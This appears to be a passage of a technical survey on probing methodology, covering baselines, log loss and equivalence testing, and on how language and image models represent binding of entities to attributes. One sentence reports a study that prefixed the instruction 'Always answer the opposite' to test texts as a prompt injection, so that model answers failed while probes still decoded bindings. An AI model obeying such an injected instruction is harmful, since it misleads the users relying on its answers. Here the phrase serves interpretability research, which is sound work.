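Chance is often the wrong baseline because a probe can do much better than chance without using anything the network has computed. In *From Encoding to Generation*, chance was 10.0% and a probe with shuffled labels scored 10.6%, but a probe on the input embeddings scored 54.5% and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 54.6%. The best layer's score of 63.6% was 53.6 points above chance but only about 9 points above either of the last two baselines.

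Error reduction makes the comparison explicit:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

This measure is the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes. For the emotion probe, it is 60% if the baseline is chance and 20% if the baseline is the input embeddings.

The choice of baseline can change how serious a gap looks. Suppose accuracy is 0.90 on full activations and 0.80 on the subspace, and the baseline, a classifier that uses only word order, scores 0.72. The full probe removes 0.18/0.28, or 64%, of the baseline's error, and the subspace probe removes 0.08/0.28, or 29%. The subspace probe therefore loses more than half of the full probe's improvement over the baseline. With a baseline of 0.50, the probes would remove 80% and 60% of the error, and the loss would be only a quarter.

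The baseline should include everything that could predict the label without the information of interest. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires both a task with random labels and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences between the texts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), one probe predicted whether a model's answer was correct more accurately than always guessing the most common outcome, but most of that advantage disappeared when the baseline used features of the prompt.

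Position in the text can also raise the baseline. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a control that gives each sequence the labels of another sequence, in their original order. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes scored about 0.24, which is the score achievable from position alone. Shuffling every label separately would have broken the link between labels and position and could have made the baseline too low.

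Error reduction is unreliable when the full probe barely beats the baseline. With a baseline of 0.72, a drop in accuracy from 0.74 on full activations to 0.73 on the subspace also halves the error reduction, but on 500 test items the difference is only five items.

### Ceiling effects and log loss

When both probes are close to 100% accurate, the gap between them is too small to show much difference. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes to distinguish morally loaded sentences from nearly identical neutral ones at 37 checkpoints from a language model's training. Average accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there until step 36,000.

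Probe accuracy can hide differences even when it is below the ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the model on three kinds of text, and the best layer's accuracy was 74% or 75% each time. The amount of noise that could be added to the activations before accuracy fell below 60% varied more, averaging 5.6 after one kind of text and 6.9 and 7.4 after the other two.

Log loss, the average of −log *p* for the true label, is often a better measure in such cases. Suppose both probes classify every test item correctly, but the full probe always gives the true label a probability of 0.99 and the subspace probe always gives it 0.75. The accuracy gap is zero, but the log loss is 0.014 bits for the full probe and 0.415 bits for the subspace probe.

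The drawback of log loss is that it penalizes overconfidence heavily. If a probe gives an item's true label a probability of 0.001, the loss on that item is about 10 bits. One such error among the 500 items would more than double the full probe's average loss. An overfitted full probe can therefore have both higher accuracy and higher log loss than the subspace probe. Choosing the penalties by log loss on the selection data reduces this problem, and both measures are worth reporting.

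Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number depends on how hard the probe is to learn as well as how well it predicts the labels. If a probe on the full activations needs more data than a subspace probe to reach the same accuracy, it also needs more bits, so the subspace can score better on this measure even when the accuracy gap is zero.

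Labels can also limit probe accuracy. If annotators mislabeled 8% of the items, even a perfect probe would score only about 92%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes "skylines" for estimating this limit, such as a model trained to predict the label from the original text. If both probes match the skyline, easy or noisy labels may explain the small gap.

### The uncertainty of a gap

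Suppose the full probe classifies 450 of 500 test items correctly and the subspace probe classifies 435 correctly. Only the full probe is correct on 40 items, and only the subspace probe is correct on 25. The gap is (40 − 25)/500, or 3.0 percentage points.

Because both probes saw the same items, only the 65 items on which they differ affect the gap. If *b* items are right only for the full probe and *c* only for the subspace probe, the standard error is

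√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*,

which is 1.6 points here. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points. If the experimenter treated the accuracies as coming from separate sets of items, the interval would be wider, from about −0.9 to 6.9.

The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that the full probe is better. But the interval also includes losses of up to six points, so the subspace probe's accuracy may not be within two points of the full probe's. The lack of a statistically significant difference isn't enough to show that there is no difference, because almost any gap would be non-significant on a small enough test set.

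To show sufficiency, the experimenter must fix a margin in advance and show that the gap is smaller. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the margin and one to rule out a gap below minus the margin. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between those two limits. In the example, the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the result does not show sufficiency at a margin of two points. Sufficiency requires only that the interval's upper limit be below the margin, since a subspace that does better than the full activation has not lost information about the label.

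Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, had the same problem when they compared two image classifiers on 400 medical pictures. Only the first classifier was right on 11 pictures, and only the second on 5. The difference of 1.5 points was not significant, but its 90% interval reached 3.25 points, just beyond their equivalence margin of 3. When they repeated the comparison by cross-validation on all 4,000 pictures, the difference was 0.4 points and the interval ran from −0.3 to 1.2, so they could conclude the classifiers were equivalent within that margin.

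Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of items needed:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² *d* / *m*²,

where *d* is the share of items on which the two classifiers differ in correctness and *m* is the margin. With *d* = 0.13 and *m* = 0.02, this comes to about 2,010 items. If the true gap is zero, that many items give an 80% chance of showing that the subspace loses less than two points. Singh uses the formula for two-sided equivalence, where the chance is only about 60%, and reaching 80% would take about 2,800 items. If the true gap is one point, even the one-sided claim needs about 8,000.

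The margin has to be chosen before the experimenter sees the interval, because afterwards they can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance. The baseline can help the experimenter choose the margin. If full accuracy is 0.90 and the baseline is 0.72, a two-point margin allows the subspace to lose about a ninth of the full probe's gain over the baseline. If the baseline is 0.86, the same margin allows it to lose half.

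### Variation over seeds and templates

The interval above reflects only the choice of test items. It is computed with both probes fixed, but the gap would also change if the subspace were fitted from another random start or on different training texts.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, distinguish variation from test items from variation between training runs. A larger test set reduces only the first. In their case study of two ways to train an image model, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence within 0.01 AUROC. An 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods truly performed the same.

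If refitting the subspace and the probes makes the gap vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, combining this with the 1.6 points from test items gives a standard error of √(1.6² + 1.5²), or 2.2 points, for a single run. Averaging over ten runs reduces this to about 1.7 points if the item error is the same in every run. More runs would help little, because almost all the remaining error comes from the test items.

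Templates are often a bigger problem in binding experiments. Texts made from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated texts. Suppose the 500 test texts come from ten templates, with 50 texts each, and the contributions of texts from the same template to the gap have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the measured gap is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as with unrelated texts, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.9 points. Even with unlimited texts from those ten templates, the standard error would still be 3.6 points.

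The experimenter can account for this by measuring how much the gap varies between templates, or by resampling whole templates instead of single texts. Testing whether the gap carries over to new wording also requires leaving some templates out of training. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, leaves out entire types of scenario.

### An audit of concept bottleneck models

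Two gaps can be hard to compare even when both are measured precisely. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) studies image models that are supposed to make decisions through concepts people can inspect. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) scores an image for concepts such as "curved beak" and predicts the bird's species from those scores. A concept embedding model (CEM) also has an internal vector for each concept, which can carry more information than the score.

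Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of each model's accuracy they could recover from the concept scores. They defined three gaps:

- The bypass gap is the accuracy of the model's own species predictor minus that of a linear probe on the concept scores.
- The embedding gap is the accuracy of a probe on the internal vectors minus that of a probe on the scores.
- The encoding gap is the accuracy of a probe on the scores minus that of a probe on the same scores after rounding each to present or absent.

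The models were trained either on concept labels for each image or on labels that were the same for every image of a species. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| | CEM, image labels | CEM, species labels | CBM, image labels | CBM, species labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own predictor | 67.5 | 76.9 | 58.2 | 72.6 |
| Probe on internal vectors | 68.6 | 75.0 | | |
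| Probe on concept scores | 52.2 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 69.0 |
| Bypass gap | 15.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Embedding gap | 16.3 | 5.3 | | |
| Encoding gap | 13.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.6 |

The embedding gap is most similar to the accuracy gap between full activations and a subspace, because it compares two probes trained in the same way on frozen values. The bypass gap compares a predictor trained with the rest of the network to a probe trained afterwards, so it reflects both missing information and the difference in training.

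For the CEM, the probe on the internal vectors came within two points of the model's own predictor under both kinds of label, so the training difference can't explain most of the 15-point gap. The CBM has no such probe, and Saralajew and colleagues warn that its bypass gap isn't directly comparable to the CEM's. A CBM's species predictor is supposed to receive only the concept scores, so the CBM's gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points may well come from the training difference alone.

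The audit also found a negative gap. In a version of the model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image, the probe on the original scores was 42.8% accurate and the probe on the rounded scores was 46.0% accurate. Rounding is nonlinear, like a sparse autoencoder's encoding step, so it can make a linear probe more accurate.

Chance accuracy in this task is 0.5%, because there are 200 species. The more informative baseline is 37.5%, the best accuracy that Saralajew and colleagues reached by predicting the species from the human annotations of each image. They treat it as a rough reference because the annotations are noisy. Relative to chance, the CEM trained on image labels reduces error by 68% with the internal vectors and 52% with the concept scores. Relative to the annotation baseline, the reductions are 50% and 24%, so using the concept scores instead of the internal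 vectors loses about half of the improvement over that baseline.

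## Binding in language models: does a small subspace suffice?

Several studies have found small subspaces that language models appear to use for binding. Most tested a subspace by editing it and checking whether the model's answers changed as predicted. These tests show that a small subspace can be enough, but not how much binding information it leaves out, because they did not compare probes on the subspace with probes on the full activation. A study of the Pythia models measured this gap in probe accuracy and found that it grew during training, but its authors concluded little from it about how the models bind.

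### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt derived the difference vector they used to swap two entities' attributes from a theory of how models bind entities to attributes. They proposed that the model attaches the same abstract marker, called a binding ID, to each entity and its attribute. If a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the activations at "Alice" and "France" would contain ID 0, and those at "Bob" and "Thailand" would contain ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country that has Bob's ID.

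They also proposed that the ID is a vector added to the rest of the activation, so that entity *e* in pair *k* has the activation *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*). If so, averaging the activations of the first and second entities separately over many texts, then subtracting the first average from the second, cancels the names and leaves *b*(1) − *b*(0). This difference is a rank-1 class-mean direction for the classes "mentioned first" and "mentioned second".

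Swapping the countries' IDs reversed almost all of the model's answers, as swapping the people's IDs had. If the theory is right, swapping both should leave the answers unchanged, and accuracy did return to at least 97%.

Feng and Steinhardt also swapped the encoded token positions of the two people while leaving the rest of their activations unchanged. The answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't matching people to countries by token position. But the ID could still encode the pairs' order, because ID 0 always belonged to the first pair and ID 1 to the second.

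Texts with three pairs give two difference vectors, which span a plane. Feng and Steinhardt erased the binding IDs in a two-pair text and added new ones from this plane, including combinations the model had not produced itself. Accuracy was consistently high when the two new IDs were far apart, but fell to near 50%, or chance, when they were close together. A subspace of rank 2 was therefore enough to tell the pairs apart.

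The vectors also transferred between tasks. On three-pair texts about people and countries, where chance is 33%, accuracy was 88% with vectors from the same task, 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, and 31% with random vectors. Vectors from texts that listed all the people before all the countries gave 87%, so the vectors don't just mark which words share a sentence. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound entities in another way, so the mechanism isn't universal.

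### An ordering direction

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked more closely at the role of order. Their texts listed the contents of seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and ended with a prompt such as "Box Z contains the". They ran PCA on Llama2-7B's layer 8 activations at the box's name in the prompt, using 1,000 texts. The boxes lay along the first principal component in the order the text mentioned them.

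Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for the first box along this component in equal steps. In one text, the model's answer changed from the coffee to the stone after one step and to the map after two. It stayed the map after three steps, then became the string, the watch and the meat, the last three objects in the text. Across many texts, the model's score for an object tended to peak when the number of steps matched the object's place in the list.

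Adding filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the text separated order from token position, because it shifted every token without changing the order of the boxes. Coordinates on the first component correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

In another control, Dai and colleagues separated order from binding by rewriting the texts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". In the original texts, an object and its box had similar coordinates on the component. If the component encoded binding, this similarity should have disappeared in the rewritten texts, but it weakened only slightly. They concluded that the component mainly encodes order. They had called it a binding ID subspace in an earlier version of the paper, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Large Language Models* (2024),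 but call it an ordering ID subspace in the published version.

The edits suggest that the model uses order to find the right object, as a reader might look up the third answer for the third question, so order is more than a nuisance to remove from the data. But even perfect recovery of order by a probe doesn't show that the model binds anything, because the same order is present when nothing is bound. Order can also be decoded well from some subspaces even though swapping them has no effect.

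### A subspace from second derivatives

The binding subspace of Feng and colleagues has rank 50, about 1% of the model's 5,120 coordinates. They wanted directions that would work in unfamiliar texts, so instead of fitting labels they asked which changes to the activations create a binding:

1. Take a text with two people and two countries, and move the binding vectors of each kind to their midpoint. The model can no longer tell who lives where, and gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5.
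2. Add a small vector *x* to the first person's activation and *y* to the first country's, and subtract the same vectors from the second person's and country's.
3. Measure *F*(*x*, *y*), the average probability of the correct answer.
4. Compute the matrix of second derivatives *H* = ∇ₓ∇ᵧ*F*. It shows which directions for a person and a country restore the binding when they change together.
5. Use a singular value decomposition to find the 50 strongest directions in *H*.

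They tested the subspace on texts with three people by swapping two people's projections onto it. Swapping these 50 directions was enough to exchange the people's countries, even when one of them was the third person, although the subspace had been fitted only on two-person texts. A competing method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to train a subspace so that swapping it changes the answers. Its subspaces worked for swapping the first and second people but not the second and third.

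Random subspaces of every rank failed to exchange the countries without also exchanging the names. Swapping full activations moves the people along with their bindings, so a smaller subspace can do better. The full activation therefore can't serve as the upper limit in a swap test the way it does in a probe test.

Feng and colleagues decoded bindings from texts that each contained six propositions about two people. They used linear probes to find the names, countries, jobs and foods in a text, then assigned each attribute to the person whose activation was most similar to the attribute's within the subspace.

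| Texts | All six correct, 50 fitted directions | All six correct, 50 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0% |
| Short stories | 55% | 0% |
| Spanish translations | 26% | 0% |

Some of the drop in Spanish comes from the word probes rather than from binding, since the food probe found the right pair of foods in only 58% of those texts. One measure gives partial credit by dividing the number of correct propositions by the number that are either true or predicted. On the templates, random directions scored 0.33 on this measure and the fitted ones scored 0.99. A probe that gave every attribute to the same person would also score 0.33, because three of its six propositions would be correct and nine distinct propositions would be either true or predicted.

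Feng and colleagues tested a prompt injection by putting "Always answer the opposite" before the templated texts. The share of texts for which the model's own answers were all correct fell from 100% to 7%, while the probes were still correct for 98%.

The subspace grouped the right words together even when both people came before both countries, so it doesn't merely detect sentence boundaries. But it doesn't represent only binding. Its similarity scores partly followed the relative order of names and attributes, and in a text with three people, they didn't clearly separate the second person from the third.

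### A grid of entities and relations

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* extends the idea to longer texts in which each entity has several attributes. For example, a table might be manufactured in Australia and designed in Italy, while a brush is designed in France. Each attribute gets two index numbers, the first for the order in which the text introduced its entity and the second for the order in which it introduced the relation type. Australia is (1, 1), Italy is (1, 2) and France is (2, 2).

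The study used partial least squares to predict the two numbers from the activation at the attribute in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. At layer 15, the fit was nearly perfect and levelled off at two to five components. When projected onto the first two components, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along another.

The low rank is less surprising given that a linear regression with two outputs can use at most two directions. If the regression can predict both numbers, two directions are enough. The result does show that the model encodes order regularly enough for a linear regression to recover it. If the model had represented the entities as unrelated points, predicting their identity would have taken more directions.

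Interventions gave evidence that the model uses the grid. When the researchers moved an attribute's activation around the plane, the model's score for that attribute was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. Perturbing activations within the subspace reduced accuracy sharply, but similar perturbations in a random subspace had little or no effect. The researchers asked questions by analogy, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so that the model couldn't answer by matching the wording of the text.

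They also shuffled the attributes of the second and third entities, so that the relations no longer appeared in the order in which the text had introduced them. A projection fitted to the original texts still predicted the index numbers in the shuffled ones, with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.8. The relation direction therefore doesn't just encode how many attributes have appeared since the entity's name. The entities always kept their order, so the entity direction could still be the ordering direction that Dai and colleagues found.

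The subspace transferred only partly between subjects such as cities and jobs. According to a shorter conference version of *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, a projection fitted to one subject typically explained 45% to 80% of the variance in another. Shifting the activations by the average difference between subjects improved the fit, but the shift differed from cell to cell, so applying the right shift to an attribute requires already knowing that attribute's index numbers.

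### What these studies compared

The four studies support compact binding, but they compared their subspaces with different things.

| Study | Rank | Comparison | Control for order of mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | 1 or 2 | Random vectors | Exchanged token positions, but IDs always followed the order of the pairs |
| Dai and colleagues | 1 | Other principal components | Varied position and relatedness separately, and found mainly order |
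| Feng and colleagues | 50 | Random and trained subspaces | Varied the sentence form, and found that similarity partly followed order |
| *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* | 2 to 5 | Other ranks, principal components and random subspaces | Shuffled the relations but not the entities |

None of them compared a probe on the full activation with a probe on the subspace, so none measured an accuracy gap. In some cases the gap can't be large. When a method recovers all six propositions in 97% of templated texts, the full activation could add at most three points. The nearly perfect fit for the grid leaves similarly little room for improvement. For the short stories, where the score was 55%, the 45-point shortfall could be due to the word probes, the subspace, or information that the model doesn't have.

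### A gap that grows during training

The closest published example of the full comparison builds on an earlier study of wrong answers. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of pairs, each with a noun and an action word called an obligation, such as "lock: balance". After a block of random tokens, the prompt ended with a query such as "The task for lock is:". They drew new pairings for every prompt, so a model could not infer the obligation from the noun alone.

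The appropriate baseline for probe accuracy is 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of noun-obligation pairs in the prompt, rather than the 4% expected from random choice among all 25 possible obligations. A probe that detected which obligations were in the prompt, but not which noun each belonged to, could reach 1/*K* by picking one of them at random. On prompts that the models got wrong, linear probes at the end of the query beat this baseline by 20 percentage points on average, across 14 models with enough errors to measure.

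Ravulapalli and colleagues controlled for order by keeping the list fixed and asking about each noun in turn. A probe that always picked the most recent obligation would give the same prediction every time and be right for only one of the *K* nouns. Instead, the probes' predictions changed with the query and beat the baseline by 37 points on average. This rules out recency as the explanation, although the model may still have used order of mention to find the obligation.

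Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, then applied a similar task to saved checkpoints from the training of Pythia models of five sizes. With six pairs per prompt, the baseline was 16.7%. At a fixed middle layer, they trained probes on three versions of the activation at the end of the query:

- the full activation
- its projection onto a gradient subspace, made from the main directions in which a small change would raise the correct obligation's output score relative to the others
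- its projection onto a class-mean subspace of the same rank, made from the average activations for the different obligations

The table gives the rank correlation of each quantity with training time. A value of +1 means the quantity rose at every checkpoint, and an asterisk marks *p* < 0.05.

| Model size | Checkpoints | Full accuracy | Full minus gradient | Gradient minus class-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
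| 160M | 9 | −0.24 | +0.98* | −0.86* |
| 410M | 10 | +0.47 | +0.83* | −0.81* |
| 1B | 14 | +0.89* | +0.86* | −0.90* |
| 1.4B | 7 | +1.00* | +0.96* | −0.89* |
| 6.9B | 7 | +0.96* | +0.95* | +0.36 |

The gap in probe accuracy between the full activation and the gradient subspace grew at all five model sizes. Accuracy on the full activation also rose in the three larger models, reaching 65–71%, but in the two smallest it showed no clear trend and ended at or barely above the baseline. The growing gap at 160M must therefore come mainly from falling accuracy on the subspace. It isn't evidence that the model stored bindings in other directions, because the probe on the full activation recovered hardly any bindings.

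The contrast between the two subspaces was less consistent. In the four smaller models, the gradient subspace did progressively worse relative to the class-mean subspace. At 6.9B, the trend was reversed but far from significant (*p* = 0.44). With only seven checkpoints, the 6.9B result is a failure to replicate rather than evidence of the opposite trend.

These correlations show the direction of each change but not its size. They also leave out full accuracy minus class-mean accuracy, which would be better evidence about compactness. A linear probe for 25 obligations can use up to 24 directions, so a small gap for class means at a low rank would be informative. A large gap for gradients could be due to the choice of subspace alone.

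Where the probe is placed also limits what the gap can show about binding. By the end of the query, the model may already have retrieved the obligation from the list. The probe could then succeed by decoding that answer, and the gap would reflect how the model represents the answer rather than how it stored the pairing at the earlier tokens.

### Why the gap does not identify a mechanism

Ravulapalli and Chadha decline to conclude that the model learns to represent the right obligation but stores it in directions that its output layer ignores. They computed the gradients using the correct answer and passed them through all the remaining layers, so the gradient subspace isn't the set of directions that the output layer reads.

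A wrong answer also doesn't mean that the output scores, or logits, lack the right one. Their counterexample has a label *Z* that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a final activation equal to *Z*, and two logits:

*S* = (0, *Z* − 2).

The second logit is −2 when *Z* = 0 and −1 when *Z* = 1. It is always below the first, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever *Z* = 1. A probe on the activation gets all of those cases right, and so does a decoder that receives both logits, because the second logit determines *Z* exactly. The output layer therefore loses no information about *Z*, even though the model's answer is wrong half the time.

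If *R* is the final activation, *S* the logits and *Ẑ* the model's answer, the uncertainty about the label can only grow from one to the next:

*H*(*Z* | *R*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *Ẑ*).

Comparing a probe with the model's answer mixes the two steps. To test whether the output layer discards information, one has to compare a decoder of the activation with a decoder of the logits.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this at two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, with differently worded prompts for training and testing. This in effect compares a full activation with a subspace. Apart from a normalisation step, each logit is a weighted sum of the final activation's coordinates, so the 25 logits depend on at most 25 directions.

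At the last checkpoint, the logit and activation decoders had almost the same log loss on the model's 193 errors. The logit decoder was better by 0.007, with a 95% interval from 0.179 better to 0.162 worse. At an early checkpoint, it was clearly better, by 1.811. An ideal activation decoder could not do worse than the logit decoder, so the activation decoder probably overfit, as it had only 20 training examples per obligation.

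The test was too weak to show that the logits keep everything. On the late errors, the activation decoder was 14% accurate and the logit decoder 18%, both close to the 16.7% baseline. In a separate experiment on the same final checkpoint, using a layer chosen on other data, a probe was correct on 95% of the errors. The change of wording, the layer or the small training set could each explain the difference.

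The model's scores suggest that some errors were near misses. In another set of 400 prompts at the final checkpoint, the model made 272 errors, and the probe was right on 225 of them. On 78 of those 225, the model gave the correct obligation a probability of at least one in six among the six obligations in the prompt. The information could still be present in the other 147, where the probability was lower, because a decoder could use the pattern of all the logits.

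Steering, which adds a vector to an activation to change the output, gave a more positive result but did not establish how it worked. Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector that pointed from the model's answer towards the probe's answer. They also tried one that pointed towards the correct answer instead, and a random vector of the same length. The table shows the share of errors that each vector corrected.

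| Model | Training step | Correct target | Probe's target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

In the 1.4B model, steering towards the correct answer already worked well at step 8,000, so the later improvement with the probe's target may mostly reflect better predictions by the probe. The 6.9B model improved with both targets, so it may also have become more responsive to steering. The saved results don't include how often the probe's target was correct on these errors, so they can't separate the two explanations.

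Steering can also make correct answers wrong. At step 8,000, steering every prompt toward the probe's target lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%, though at the end of training it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. The steering vectors came from the probe's weights rather than from the gradient or class-mean subspace, so their success doesn't show which of those subspaces the model uses. It also doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction when it isn't steered.

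### An additive code in a small transformer

It is easier to see how a binding code can work in a model small enough to analyse completely. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer trained to retrieve facts from a list. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project write-up with the same design and matching results, gives more detail. Each prompt contained five to eight facts, each made of an entity, a relation and a value, then a query naming a relation and an entity. The model always returned the correct value.

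At the comma after each fact, one attention head in the first layer wrote an "address" made from the entity and the relation, and another wrote the value. The second layer compared the query with all the addresses and retrieved the value stored with the matching one. Linear probes identified the combination of entity and relation with 100% accuracy. But each comma had only one entity and one relation to encode, and probes also recovered each of those perfectly, so recovering the two separately was enough to identify the combination.

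The more informative result is the form of the address. The researchers averaged the activations for each of the 1,000 combinations of entity *e* and relation *r*, and fitted

address(*e*, *r*) ≈ μ + *u*ₑ + *v*ᵣ,

where μ is the overall average, *u*ₑ depends only on the entity and *v*ᵣ only on the relation. This explained 99.8% of the variance between combinations, so the model had not learned a separate vector for each one.

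An additive code can still have high rank. If the 1,000 combinations come from 100 entities and 10 relations, the entity vectors can span up to 99 directions around their average and the relation vectors up to 9, for a total of up to 108 of the 256 dimensions in the model's activations. The study didn't compare probes on the full activations with probes on a subspace, so it doesn't show how many of those directions a probe needs.

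An intervention confirmed that the model used the addresses. When the researchers copied the matching address to the wrong fact, the model no longer clearly favoured either value. When they also corrupted the original address, it switched to the wrong value. The right value's logit was 24.46 higher than the wrong value's before the intervention and 24.49 lower after both changes.

The results from sparse autoencoders were less clear. After the first layer, the best single feature for each value had an average F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). For combinations of entity and relation, the average was only 0.195, even though a linear probe on the same activations was 100% accurate. The model still solved the task perfectly when the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the original activations, so the reconstructions had kept the information.

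The low score is expected from an additive code. If a feature that perfectly detects an entity were used to detect that entity paired with one particular relation out of ten equally common ones, it would find every case but be right only a tenth of the time, giving an F1 score of 0.18. But the autoencoders didn't cleanly recover entities and relations separately either. The best features averaged 0.59 for entities and 0.78 for relations at the output of the head that writes the address, where both should have been easiest to find.

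The additive code works because the model stores each fact in the activation at its own comma. If it added the facts about Greg and Laura together in a single activation, the sum "Greg + nurse + Laura + physicist" would be the same after their jobs were swapped. A code that multiplies each person's vector by the vector for their job, such as a tensor product, could distinguish the two assignments.

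## Binding codes that combine features by multiplication

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product *ab*. For example, *a* could be the binding ID at a person's name and *b* the binding ID at a job. The job belongs to the person exactly when the IDs match, which means *ab* = +1.

The label is +1 at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each class has an average activation of (0, 0), so a linear probe trained on log loss learns nothing and scores 50%. The class averages also coincide after a projection onto any subspace, so every subspace probe scores 50% too. The gap is zero for every subspace, even though the activation determines the label exactly. (This is the exclusive-or again, so a boundary chosen purely for accuracy could reach 75%, but a probe on its one direction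 would also show no gap.)

A quadratic probe can also use products of pairs of coordinates, so it scores 100% on the full activation. The subspace probe has to be quadratic too, because a linear one would produce a gap of 50 points even if the subspace were the whole activation.

When both probes are quadratic, the gap again depends on the subspace. A probe on *a* alone scores 50%. A probe on the diagonal direction (1, 1) scores 100% because it can square the sum *a* + *b*, which gives 4 when the label is +1 and 0 when it is −1. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate lowers the best quadratic probe's accuracy to about 96% on the full activation and 89% on the diagonal.

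The limit of *K* − 1 directions holds only for linear probes. A quadratic probe computes *h*ᵀ*Wh* plus linear terms and can use as many directions as the rank of the matrix *W*, so even a single yes-or-no label can need many directions.

Quadratic probes also overfit more easily. On 5,120 coordinates, a quadratic probe has about 13 million separate weights for the products, compared with 1,275 on a subspace of rank 50. One remedy is to build *W* from two much smaller matrices.

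Dawlah and colleagues used a quadratic probe to check whether the J-space's low scores were due to the limits of linear probes. On pairs of people absent from the training data, at the token of the person in question, the quadratic probe scored 0.522 on the J-space in one model and 0.449 in another. The same kind of probe did better on a random subspace, so the limits of linear probes probably don't explain the low scores. However, the quadratic probe used only a random selection of products and could have missed the relevant ones.

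### Binding information in an image model

The summary token of an image model gives a clear case of binding that linear probes miss. Huang and colleagues measured how much of its binding information goes beyond the features. Their subtraction works because the object code determines the feature code. Information about the objects therefore splits into two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *I*(*F*; *Z*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*).

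The last term is the information the representation *Z* carries about the objects beyond which features are present. It is zero if the network encodes the features perfectly but encodes nothing about which ones belong to the same object.

Each picture used six of eight colours and six of eight shapes. These allow 36 objects, of which 18 were present. A probe that answers "absent" for all 64 colour-shape combinations is right about 46 of them, or 71.9%. Detecting which colours and shapes are in the picture doesn't improve this score. A probe that answers "present" for all 36 allowed combinations is also right about 46, the 18 present objects and the 28 combinations with a missing colour or shape.

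The table shows results for DINOv2-Large's summary token, with error reduction measured from the 71.9% baseline. The object code contains 39.9 bits, of which 32.9 remain once the features are known.

| Probe | Error reduction | Binding information | Part beyond the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37.4% | 5.7 bits | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Quadratic | 63.0% | 17.9 bits | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Deep network | 64.4% | 19.4 bits | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |

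The linear probe removed over a third of the baseline's errors but recovered almost no binding beyond the features. This is partly because each probe also received the correct answers for the objects earlier in a fixed list. Every picture has exactly 18 objects, so those answers help the probe predict the remaining ones even if the activation contains no binding. Error reduction alone would have made the linear probe look much better at recovering binding than it was.

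As in the opening example, a small accuracy gap between linear probes on this token's full activation and on a subspace of it would not be evidence that the subspace contains the binding.

The deep network recovers only slightly more than the quadratic probe, which suggests that most of the recoverable binding is quadratic. Huang and colleagues also tested a more restricted quadratic probe, which multiplies a projection for the colour by a projection for the shape. The probes for "red square" and "red circle" share the weights for "red". With a sixth of the weights, this restricted probe still reduced error by 57.7%. The conclusion that the token holds less than half the binding information assumes that the deep network performs nearly as well as the best possible probe.

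A probe that applied attention over the spatial tokens and then a quadratic readout recovered 31.0 of the 32.9 bits beyond the features. When the object was present, the probe's attention was almost always highest on the patch that showed it.

### What averaging over an image removes

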